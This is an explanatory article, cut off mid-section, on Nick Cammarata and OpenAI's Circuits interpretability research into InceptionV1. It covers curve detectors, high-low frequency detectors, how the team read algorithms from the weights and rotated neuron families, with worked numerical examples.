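# Nick Cammarata's Circuits research at OpenAI and the view of neural networks as black boxes

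## InceptionV1, its neurons and the OpenAI team that studied them

Nick Cammarata is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. From about 2018, a small team at OpenAI, which Cammarata joined, studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. The team published its findings as the Circuits articles in Distill, an online journal. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) calls that series the original project of mechanistic interpretability. Cammarata later turned to language models and now works at Goodfire, a San Francisco company that builds tools for inspecting and editing AI models.

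Accounts of this work disagree about whether it supported the view of neural networks as black boxes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the series, contrasted its findings with the "typical picture of neural networks as a black box" and reported that neurons seemed understandable. But the headline of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) credited Cammarata with helping to prove that AI was a tangled black box. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, likewise describes him as having long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail.

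There is some support for both descriptions. The 2020 essay also reported polysemantic neurons, which appear to respond to several unrelated things, and proposed superposition, the idea that a network stores extra features by spreading them over shared neurons. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that this evidence misled much of the field, himself included, into believing that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. The headline has some basis, though "prove" is too strong a word for what the team did in 2020.

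### Three meanings of "black box"

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "black box", which people use for at least three different complaints. Answering one of them may not answer the others.

Sometimes "black box" means only that nobody has looked inside. Someone who judges a model by its inputs and outputs is treating it as a black box, whatever is inside. Goodfire uses the phrase this way in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, where it promises to move customers "beyond black-box inputs and outputs". Anyone with a copy of the model can easily look inside, since they can record every number in the calculation.

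A more serious complaint is that the recorded numbers have no meaning a person could put into words. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe this complaint in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* when they write that people long regarded networks as opaque and did not expect their neurons to be interpretable as they stand. The Circuits work bears most directly on this complaint.

Someone could also know what every part of a network does and still be unable to say how the whole will behave. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a short forum post by testingthewaters (2026), praises Goodfire's recent work on neurons, then returns to one of the field's original motives, which was to foresee harmful behaviour before anyone encounters it. Olah and colleagues acknowledged the gap in 2020, writing that it is very hard to make reliably true statements about a whole network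 and that statements about small circuits are much narrower in scope. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about the whole network down into claims about circuits, but they did not demonstrate this.

Public statements rarely separate these complaints. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He could mean that a network's parts can't be understood, that its overall behavior can't be predicted, or both.

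### Neurons, weights and convolutions

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its basic unit is the neuron, which outputs a single number, its activation. To compute it, the neuron multiplies each activation it receives from the layer before by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a function, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), that turns any negative total into zero:

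activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the earlier activations, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Inputs with positive weights excite the later neuron, and inputs with negative weights inhibit it. Suppose b is zero and a neuron takes input from a wheel detector with weight 1.5 and a fur detector with weight −0.5. If the wheel detector outputs 2 and the fur detector outputs 1, the total is 3 − 0.5, so the activation is 2.5. If the fur detector outputs 8 instead, the total is −1 and the activation is zero.

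During training, a program repeatedly shows the network labelled images and adjusts every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. Because no engineer chooses the weights or assigns each neuron a function, it is an open question whether the neurons mean anything.

Most layers in an image model are convolutions. A convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a detector for a shape works wherever the shape appears. In a 5×5 convolution, 25 weights link an earlier detector to a later one, one for each relative position. These weights form a grid that shows where the earlier feature has to appear to excite the later neuron.

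Running one detector over all positions produces a map of activations, which engineers call a channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier Distill article on the same network, uses "neuron" only for one channel at one position. The Circuits articles use it for the whole channel, because every position shares the same weights. By that definition, InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons.

### The network and its training images

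Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced the design, codenamed Inception, in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They entered a 22-layer version, GoogLeNet, in that year's ImageNet competition. The Circuits articles call this network InceptionV1.

InceptionV1 starts with a few ordinary convolutions, and the rest is mostly a stack of modules. *A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2018) explains that each module runs several convolutions side by side on the same input and merges their outputs into one layer. *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019) gives the sizes as 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5, with a ReLU after every convolution. The 1×1 convolutions mix the channels at each position separately. Inside a module, they often come before a larger convolution to reduce the number of channels it takes as input.

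That squeeze makes the weights harder to read, because it puts two sets of them between one layer and the next. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets together and read the product as one. They acknowledged that this skips a ReLU between the two, so the weights they show are a close approximation of what the network computes.

The modules have names such as mixed3b and mixed4e, usually shortened to 3b and 4e, and those with higher numbers are further from the input image. Early layers detect edges and curves, while later ones detect things like wheels and floppy ears.

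ImageNet, the source of the training images, is a collection of more than 14 million pictures that people sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The competition used a subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built the benchmark and report that more than fifty institutions took part. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a model's five best guesses. GoogLeNet won in 2014 with an error of 6.7%, compared with 16.4% for the 2012 winner, AlexNet, and roughly 5% for a trained person. The OpenAI team was therefore studying a network that classified images accurately, although it was old by 2020.

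*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 categories and only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A network that has to tell 118 breeds apart needs a lot of detectors for fur, snouts and ears, and Olah and colleagues found many neurons devoted to dogs. Dogs appear often in the Circuits articles, which reflects the dataset at least as much as anything about neural networks in general.

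### Two ways to see what a neuron detects

The team used two basic methods to find out what makes a neuron respond. One is to run real images through the network and collect those that produce high activations, called dataset examples. The other, feature visualization, creates an image from scratch.

Feature visualization starts from random noise. A program calculates how the neuron's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

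new image = old image + step size × (rate of change of the activation with respect to each pixel)

After many rounds, the noise has turned into an image that strongly activates the neuron. Without further constraints, this image is a mess of fine, high-frequency patterns that no photograph contains. *Feature Visualization* describes remedies for this. A program can penalise fine noise, or it can shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. It can also use a second model that has learned what natural images look like, but then it becomes unclear which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from the second model.

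The team used both dataset examples and optimized images because the two methods fail in different ways. A neuron whose dataset examples are all dogs might be responding to dogs, fur, or the lawns dogs stand on. An optimized image helps separate these possibilities because optimization adds only what raises the neuron's activation. But it tends to produce a single extreme example and can miss other things the neuron responds to, while dataset examples cover the full range from weak to strong activations.

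The optimized image for unit 143 in layer 4a suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The researchers then generated several images at once, adding a term to the calculation that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, so fur texture seemed a better description. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and one of them was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

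With either method, a person still has to look at the pictures and name what they have in common to decide what a neuron is for. Nearly all the evidence in this field involves this kind of judgement.

### The three claims of 2020

Olah and colleagues published their essay on 10 March 2020 and built it around three claims that they called speculative. They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two have lasted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The team thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even at the risk of a similar mistake.

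The team's first claim was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that people can study and understand them rigorously. They defined a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. A single neuron is the simplest case. This definition allowed for a known problem with treating each neuron as a feature. *Feature Visualization* had already shown a neuron that responded to both animal faces and cars, and had questioned whether neurons were the right units. It also reported that randomly chosen combinations often looked interpretable, though less often than single neurons did. In 2020 the team mostly worked with single neurons and kept combinations as a fallback.

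Many researchers doubted this claim. Some held that image networks respond mainly to texture and local structure, and that neurons which seem to detect objects do not. The dispute is hard to settle because a detector for a texture that nearly always comes with an object is hard to tell apart from a detector for the object. The team replied that after thousands of hours of looking, they had come to believe that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, was understandable, though they gave no percentage.

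The team also claimed that people can understand circuits, which are sets of features, often fewer than a dozen, together with the weights that connect them. This was more unusual than the claim about features. Researchers had been looking at what excites neurons for years, but reading the weights offered a way to explain how a neuron comes to detect what it does. It also made the work easier to test, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited, then make the edit and check.

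The last claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks. The team called its evidence for this anecdotal. They had found a couple of simple features recurring in several designs, including AlexNet and InceptionV3, and in networks trained on a different set of images, Places365. Universality affects how useful it is to study one old network. If the claim is true, researchers could build something like a periodic table of visual features and use it across models. Otherwise, they would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

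Along with the claims, the team proposed a plan to go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and try to understand each one and its connections. Ten thousand neurons is a lot, but a group could take them on. The team invited outsiders to join through an open chat channel and to publish short articles on single circuits or small families of neurons, alongside critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields.

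### Who did what

The essay ends with a note on who contributed what. Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018 and built several of the tools for doing so. Gabriel Goh extended this work and discovered the first motif (a pattern that recurs across many circuits), which was the use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialised. Cammarata then traced much larger and deeper circuits, greatly increased the number of neurons the team could explain, and studied curve detectors in detail. He also introduced the comparison with systems biology, where the idea of a circuit motif comes from. Ludwig Schubert analysed another family of neurons, the high-low frequency detectors, and worked on the software with Michael Petrov, Shan Carter and Cammarata.

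Olah wrote most of the text, while Cammarata helped develop its framing and revise it. So Cammarata was a central member of the team, but neither the case for readable neurons nor the idea of superposition was his alone. *Curve Circuits* (2021), a later article in the series, warns that contributions to the different Circuits papers are hard to separate.

Cammarata says he was working with Olah in 2019 when they found the circuit that the essay would present as superposition. *Curve Circuits* came out on 30 January 2021, and that year he also co-wrote a paper on multimodal neurons with Goh and others. In 2023 OpenAI published the results of a project he had started there, which used language models to write explanations of the neurons in other language models.

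He had left OpenAI by 15 August 2024, when Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, quoted him in support of the new company and described him as "formerly at OpenAI". Deng did not name him as part of Goodfire. By 27 May 2025 he was the first author of a post on Goodfire's research blog about painting with the concepts inside an image-generating model, so he probably joined between those dates. In October 2026 he published his essay withdrawing the 2020 reading of the evidence, and on 10 November he and four Goodfire colleagues published the companion paper on neurons in language models (Tigges and colleagues).

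## Testing what a single neuron detects: the curve detectors

The OpenAI team needed at least one convincing case to show that neurons are understandable, and they put the most work into the curve detectors, a family of ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined how these neurons behave and left the question of how they are built from weights to a later article.

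Curves suited the purpose because they are only slightly more complex than edges, which most researchers already accepted that the first layer of an image network detects. Many doubted that later neurons detect things like ears or cars. Curves are also easy to draw, so the team could make test images at will, and layer 3b is close enough to the input that they could trace the connections back to the pixels.

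Each detector responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. It responds most to curves at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from that orientation. Brightness and texture make little difference, though the detector responds slightly more if the two sides of the curve differ in colour or if short lines stick out at right angles to it. The team called the effect of these short lines "combing" and suggested several possible explanations, such as the spokes of wheels and the markings on clocks, without favouring any of them.

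"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, so the article separated four claims. Causality means the curve itself raises the neuron's activation, rather than something that often appears with curves. Generality means the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. Purity means it has no meaningful second function. Family means the ten neurons together cover every orientation. Purity matters most for the argument about polysemantic neurons and is the hardest to establish.

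In their opening essay, Olah and colleagues had already outlined seven arguments that the curve detectors do detect curves. They offered these as a general toolkit for checking a claim about any neuron.

### Optimized images and photographs

In feature visualization, optimizing an image to excite a curve detector reliably produced a curve, even when the team added the term that favours varied images. This is evidence against the idea that the neuron responds to something that merely appears alongside curves in photographs. It is also unlikely, given this result, that the neuron responds about equally to two different things, though something else could still excite it weakly.

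The team also used dataset examples to argue that these neurons detect curves. They focused on one neuron, 3b:379, because some of the work had to be done by hand. Its activation is above zero in only 11% of cases. The team sampled images across the whole range, including those with a negative total before the ReLU. The strongest activations came from curves that looked like the optimized image. Weak activations came from imperfect curves, which were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise flawed. Images with values near zero mostly showed straight lines or had no arcs, and the most negative totals came from curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation.

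Many of the images that most strongly activate 3b:379 are of clocks, so someone looking only at the top examples might call it a clock detector. To check, the team used attribution, which splits a neuron's weighted sum into the contribution of each earlier neuron. When they generated a picture of the features that contributed most, it showed curves, for the clocks as well as for other images.

Without seeing the activations, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves with an opposing orientation, and unrelated images. When the team later compared his labels with the activations, the groups separated cleanly. This is good evidence that strong activations go with curves. But Cammarata was the only labeller and co-wrote the article, so the test would be more convincing if outsiders repeated it.

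### Drawn curves and angles

Clear curves are rare in photographs and don't come labelled with their radius or orientation, so for the argument from synthetic examples, the team drew its own curves and varied radius and orientation separately. Some simple drawings raised the activation of neuron 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape had little effect, which supports the claim of generality.

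Tight curves excited the neuron over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones did. This fits the geometry, because a tighter curve contains more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them.

A neuron that responded to any shape with roughly the right slant might also pass these tests. The team therefore drew angles made of two straight lines. The neuron responded somewhat when either line matched part of its curve, and most when the whole angle came closest to the curve. When they gradually rounded the corner, the neuron's highest activation rose at each step. This suggests that the neuron responds to angles because they partly match its curve, not because it detects angles separately.

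The team could not draw every possible shape, so some untested shape might also excite the neuron. They called the detectors fragile because changes to the drawings too small for a person to notice could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve detector" describes the neuron's general behaviour well, but it can't be used to predict the exact activation for a given image.

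### Following a curve as it turns

The joint tuning argument uses rotation. The team took photographs that excited one detector, rotated them, and recorded the activations of the whole family.

An idealised example shows what to expect. Ten detectors spaced evenly around a circle would be 36 degrees apart. Suppose each has a maximum activation of 100 and a bell-shaped response:

activation = 100 × exp(−d² / (2 × 15²))

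Here d is the angle in degrees between the curve and the detector's best orientation, and 15 sets the width of the bell. These numbers are only for illustration. For three neighbouring detectors, with best orientations of 0, 36 and 72 degrees, the activations would be:

| Orientation of the curve | Detector at 0° | Detector at 36° | Detector at 72° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| 10° | 80 | 22 | 0 |
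| 18° | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| 30° | 14 | 92 | 2 |
| 36° | 6 | 100 | 6 |
| 54° | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| 72° | 0 | 6 | 100 |

At 18 degrees, the curve is halfway between two detectors and excites both equally. As it rotates further, the second detector responds most strongly, and then the third. A clock detector, by contrast, would keep responding to a clock as it rotated.

The real detectors follow this pattern, with a bell-shaped bump for each neuron, so they appear to detect rotated versions of the same thing. The drawn curves matter because rotation alone can't show what that thing is.

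*Curve Detectors* shows that the ten neurons are also unevenly spaced across orientations, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons in the layer, called double curve detectors, respond to curves in two different orientations and help fill these gaps. Gorton later found more curve detectors in the gaps using a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a few active items from a long learned list.

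### Arguments from the weights

The remaining three arguments are rarely available to someone studying an animal's brain, because they require access to every connection.

Olah and colleagues could read a method for finding curves from the weights leading into the curve detectors, and they saw no sign of a second cause of activation. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on which images someone thought to try. However, the team did not understand the role of many smaller weights, whose effects can add up.

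Another argument is that later neurons that detect circles, spirals and 3D curvature all take input from the curve detectors in the way one would expect. This makes it unlikely that the response to curves is a side effect with no role in the network. But the argument depends on having interpreted the later neurons correctly, and the network could also use the curve detectors for other things through weaker connections.

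The last argument is that the team could build curve detectors themselves. According to Olah's conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, they wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* compared the handmade detectors with the originals on drawn curves and found that they behaved similarly across a range of radii and orientations. A vague or badly wrong explanation would probably not have produced a working copy. The comparison shows that the method is enough to detect curves, but because it used curves as the test, it leaves open whether the original neurons do something else as well.

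### What the seven arguments could miss

Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the arguments do not fully exclude the possibility that a curve detector also responds to something other than curves, but concluded that any such stimulus must be rare or cause weaker activations. They believed the evidence met the standards neuroscientists apply to similar claims.

Drawing curves, rotating curves and comparing a handmade copy on curves were all tests based on the assumption that curves are what matters, so they were unlikely to reveal that a neuron also detects something else. The varied optimized images, the photographs and the incoming weights were more likely to reveal this. The case that the neurons detect only curves therefore rests mostly on the images, photographs and weights, and it is weaker than the case for the other claims.

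A neuron that seems to detect two things can also turn out to detect one, once someone finds a better description. In the next layer, neuron 4a:406 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Its dataset examples showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, and a circle tilted in three dimensions explained all of its responses. The researchers used this neuron as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

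### Why weak activations are harder to interpret

If a curve detector has a second function, it is most likely to show up among the weak activations. These are hard to interpret partly because an activation is a single number, and many combinations of excitation and inhibition can produce a small one. Excitation of 12 and inhibition of 2 give a total of 10, but so do excitation of 300 and inhibition of 290. The first combination might come from an image with a faint trace of a curve, and the second from one with a strong curve and something that nearly cancels it. A very high total is less ambiguous because it requires a lot of excitation and little inhibition.

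Weak activations are also harder to label. Many images that weakly excited 3b:379 appeared to contain no curve, but attribution revealed subtle ones that Cammarata had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had afterimages that made it hard to tell whether a faint curve was really there. Cammarata and his coauthors suggested that the neuron was better than a person at detecting curves in these cases. That may be true, but attribution is a less independent check than it seems, because the neurons feeding 3b:379 include earlier curve detectors. A picture of their contributions may look curved even when the image contains little more than noise.

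Positive activations also become exponentially rarer as they get stronger, and the strong ones are too rare to see on an ordinary plot. This magnifies labelling mistakes. If a person wrongly labels 1% of a million weakly activating images as curves, the 10,000 false curves could easily outnumber all the strong activations. When the team adjusted for how often each activation level occurs, the neuron responded weakly or not at all to most of the images labelled as curves. They thought this was at least partly due to labelling error, so they did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

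It isn't obvious how much the weak activations matter to the network. The team's answer was to weight each activation by its size:

contribution to the average = activation × how often it occurs

Each image counts in proportion to its activation, so 100 images with an activation of 10 contribute 1,000, and two images with an activation of 400 contribute 800. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. "Curve Detectors" calls the measure conservative and attributes the other 45% to labelling errors or to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. This explanation is plausible, but 45% is a large share to attribute to errors and noise, and the paper does not show that they account for all of it.

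Evidence from other neurons suggests that weak activations can't be ignored. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. Lower activations often came from very different inputs, which the top examples did not reliably predict. They proposed describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts instead of giving it one label. The team had examined 3b:379 across its whole range, so this doesn't refute their account of it, but it counts against judging other neurons by their top examples. Gorton avoided that mistake by sampling images from ten equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation.

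In his 2026 essay, Cammarata says that including weak activations tends to add related things to a neuron's job rather than unrelated ones. He also acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on the activation cutoff. For example, the curve detector 3b:379 responds to curves at high activations. At lower activations it also responds to edges and angles, which could count as part of the same job or as extra jobs.

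### High-low frequency detectors

The team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months, although they said they had understood the basics at first glance. It is also unclear how typical such interpretable neurons are. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) describes experiments that tested how well people could understand single units in various image models. Neither larger models nor larger training datasets made the units easier to understand.

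Another worry was that the approach might work only for features people already had in mind. Curves are an obvious feature for a visual system to detect, and neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animals. The team's best answer was a family of fifteen neurons in layer 3a that they had not expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) explains that these neurons respond when one side of a patch of an image has fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurred.

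Typical examples include the latticework of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head against an out-of-focus background. The neurons often respond at the edges of objects, but they also respond to the text of a watermark and to the line between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen. The team tested them much as it had tested the curve detectors. It drew patterns with a different frequency on each side, then varied the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full circle.

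The weights helped to explain how the detectors work and what they are for. Each combines the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for high frequencies and one for low, in a different spatial arrangement. Of the twenty neurons in layer 3b with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. These neurons mostly respond the same way whichever side has the fine detail, which makes sense if the network uses the change in detail as a sign that one object ends and another begins.

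The team found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In 2020, Olah and colleagues also raised the possibility that artificial networks could predict features not yet known in animals. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate.

Evidence from mice now supports this suggestion. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. Overnight they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response, then used it to generate images that differed from one another as much as possible while still exciting a chosen neuron. They showed these images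 to the same mice the next day.

For many neurons, one part of the image could contain any piece of a particular texture, while the other part needed a fixed pattern. Images built this way produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31% for images that used texture throughout. In about 76.5% of the neurons, the textured part had the higher frequency. Ding and colleagues say this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, and suggest that both help to find object boundaries.

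This gives some support to the claim that similar features form in different networks, especially since the method did not assume any particular pattern. The match is not exact, because the low-frequency part of the mouse neurons needs a specific pattern, while the artificial detectors respond to low frequencies more generally. The frequency comparison also relied on images generated by the predictive model, although the researchers confirmed in living mice that such images excite the neurons. They have not yet tested whether the result holds in other species, including primates.

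## Reading an algorithm from the weights: the curve circuits

Most of the tests on the curve detectors examine what these neurons respond to, not how a network that starts from pixels comes to detect curves. To explain that, the OpenAI team turned to the weights. In his conference slides, Olah divided reverse engineering a network into two steps, first understanding the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. The steps have to go in this order because a weight of 0.8 between two neurons means nothing to someone who doesn't know what either neuron detects.

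*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares reading a network's weights to working out what a compiled computer program does. The weights are like the program's instructions, but the values they act on have no names. The team used feature visualizations as names, so a small picture of a curve stands for a curve detector in their diagrams. Researchers had often published pictures of the first layer's weights, which are easy to read because they apply directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels. As far as the team knew, nobody before the Circuits project had read meaningful algorithms from the weights between later layers.

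### How a grid of weights detects a curve

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal position, vertical position, earlier neuron and later neuron. Choosing one neuron from each layer leaves a flat grid that a person can look at. The later neuron adds up the contributions from all its grids:

activation = max(0, Σᵢ Σₚ Wᵢ(p) × aᵢ(p) + b)

Here i runs over the earlier neurons and p over the positions in the grid. Wᵢ(p) is the weight for neuron i at position p, aᵢ(p) is that neuron's activation there, and b is the constant.

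The curve detectors in layer 3b take most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Olah and colleagues found that when an early and a later curve detector share an orientation, the positive weights in the grid between them form a curve, with zeros or small negative weights around it. Each short stretch of a long curve is slightly curved, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short curves along the longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path.

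A simplified example shows what this arrangement does. Suppose a later neuron detects arches, and its grid for an early arch detector looks like this:

```
0  0  0  0  0
0  1  1  1  0
1  0  0  0  1
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
```

Its grid for an early cup detector, which prefers the opposite orientation, has −1 wherever this one has 1. In this example, the constant is zero. Each early detector outputs 4 for a curve at its preferred orientation and 1 for a curve at the opposite one.

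| Image | Input from arch detector | Input from cup detector | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch along all five positions | 20 | −5 | 15 |
| Arch touching two positions | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Cup touching two positions | 2 | −8 | 0 |
| Busy texture that excites both detectors fully at all five positions | 20 | −20 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the cup would produce a weak activation of 2, and the busy texture would excite the neuron as strongly as a perfect arch does.

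The real weights are more detailed. If the two detectors differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that better matches the early detector. We would expect this if the later neuron combines short curves into a longer one, since a curve's orientation changes along its length.

### Reading through a narrow layer

Where a narrow 1×1 convolution lies between two layers, the team multiplied the two sets of weights to get one grid for each pair of neurons:

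W(p) = Σₖ Aₖ × Bₖ(p)

Aₖ is the weight from the earlier neuron to channel k of the narrow layer, and Bₖ(p) is the weight from that channel to the later neuron at position p. Suppose there are two channels, with A₁ = 0.5 and A₂ = −0.2, and at some position B₁ = 2 and B₂ = −1. The combined weight at that position is 0.5 × 2 + (−0.2) × (−1), or 1.2.

The ReLU between the two sets makes this inexact. If only the earlier neuron is active, the second channel's total is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. The real effect is then 1.0 per unit of activation instead of 1.2. If other neurons keep the second channel above zero, 1.2 is correct. The team accepted this error because channels in narrow layers often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than channels in the wider layers on either side.

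Voss and colleagues called these products expanded weights and also used them to read connections across whole layers. Neuron 3b:208, for example, detects a black and white centre surrounded by colour. Its strongest inputs are neurons that detect black and white on one side and colour on the other. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that together these inputs detect an absence of colour in the middle.

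The method can also hide a connection completely. The boundary detector 3b:345 responds to a change between fine detail and smoothness in either direction. It takes input from high-low frequency detectors, some of which respond to fine detail on the left and others to fine detail on the right. Suppose an earlier neuron for fine detail has a weight of 2 to one detector and −2 to its opposite, and both detectors have a weight of 1 to the boundary detector. The expanded weight is 2 − 2, which is zero, so the neuron appears to have no effect. But if the neuron's activation is 5, the first detector outputs 10 and the ReLU sets the second's output to zero, so the boundary detector receives 10. The team knew about this case because they had also looked at the layer in between.

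### From edges to curves

*Curve Circuits* traces the curve detectors back through the earlier layers. The first convolutions contain Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular orientation. These feed into rough line detectors, which feed into clearer line detectors and early curve detectors. The curve detectors in layer 3b combine the lines and the early curves. At each step, the positive weights follow the shape that the later neuron detects.

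The curves also become cleaner from layer to layer. *Curve Detectors* describes two kinds of curve detector in the third convolutional layer, conv2d2. One kind prefers several nested curves of increasing radius. The team believed this helps later detectors respond to curves of many sizes. The other prefers a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it. Later curve detectors take input from this second kind, which partly explains their slight preference for such lines.

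Detectors in conv2d2 also respond weakly to curves turned 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, and the team called these responses echoes. The curve detectors in the next layer, 3a, still have echoes but otherwise look much like those in 3b, where the echoes are gone. The negative weights from opposite orientations plausibly explain the change, since they would cancel these weak responses, as they do for the cup in the example above.

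### Rotated copies of the same weights

A person doesn't have to work out each curve detector separately, because the ten neurons have nearly the same weights, turned to different angles. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described many such families. They borrowed the term equivariance from mathematics, where a function f is equivariant if

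f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is an image, f(x) is the list of ten activations, and g is a rotation. Rotating the image and then recording the activations gives the same result as recording the activations and then shifting the list. If ten evenly spaced detectors output (9, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), rotating the image by 36 degrees gives (1, 9, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The real detectors satisfy this only roughly, because their spacing is uneven.

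The symmetry reduces the number of weights to interpret. Ten early detectors and ten later ones are connected by 100 grids of weights. If the family were perfectly symmetrical, the grids for pairs of detectors separated by the same angle would be rotated copies of each other, so ten grids would describe all 100. Olah and colleagues compared this to finding one function copied throughout a program.

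Many neurons in the early layers are rotated copies of one another, but the network has other kinds of copies too. Circle detectors appear at many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones later. Some neurons detect the same pattern in different colours, and the middle layers have many mirror-image pairs. The network can also combine a family of copies into a neuron whose response doesn't depend on the differences between them. For example, curve detectors at all orientations, arranged around a ring, produce a circle detector. The same pattern of weights builds circle detectors of different sizes from curve detectors of matching sizes.

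The team used this symmetry to make a prediction about a different network. They trained an ImageNet model in which half the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but the layer corresponding to 3b learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including curve detectors, boundary detectors and neurons for fur parting in a particular direction. This is useful evidence because the prediction could have failed, but the design forced the model to have rotated copies of something. The result therefore supports the team's account of which features form more than it supports the idea that rotated copies form naturally.

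*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examined the curve detectors with a method that looks for small groups of directions instead of single ones. One such group covered every orientation of curve as a connected whole, while individual neurons and the items of a sparse autoencoder each covered a narrow range. On this account, the ten neurons are readable but are coarse samples of something continuous, and the family is a better unit of explanation than any one member. The 2020 articles also nearly always explained curve detectors as a family.

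### Building the circuit by hand

In their most demanding test, the team built the circuit themselves, setting the weights according to their explanation of the algorithm without copying the originals. Olah wrote the first version, and Cammarata expanded it for *Curve Circuits*. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, the researcher Neel Nanda estimates that the circuit has about 50,000 parameters. A short program could fill in so many values because most of them are rotated copies of a few patterns.

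The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals on drawn curves, but they were less robust to colour and texture because the team left out the input that the natural shape detectors take from neurons for texture and other surface properties. The copy therefore reproduces the part of the circuit that deals with shape but lacks much of what makes the original useful on photographs.

Nanda describes a further test in which the team put the handmade neurons into the model and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. This is a harder test than drawn curves because the later layers have to work with the replacements on real images. If the original neurons also did something else important, replacing them should reduce accuracy. The recovery is stronger evidence if accuracy falls a lot when the curve neurons are removed without replacement, but removing ten neurons from a network of 10,000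 might have little effect.

In a podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called writing weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems". A working handwritten copy is strong evidence that the team's algorithm can detect curves, but it doesn't prove that the original network uses the same algorithm, just as two programs can sort a list correctly in different ways. The evidence that the original uses it is stronger here because the team had also found the algorithm in the original weights.

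### Dog heads facing left and right

The curve circuit detects simple shapes, and the connections from early to later curve detectors span only two layers. To show that the approach could work for more complex circuits, Olah and colleagues described a four-layer circuit that detects dog heads from either side.

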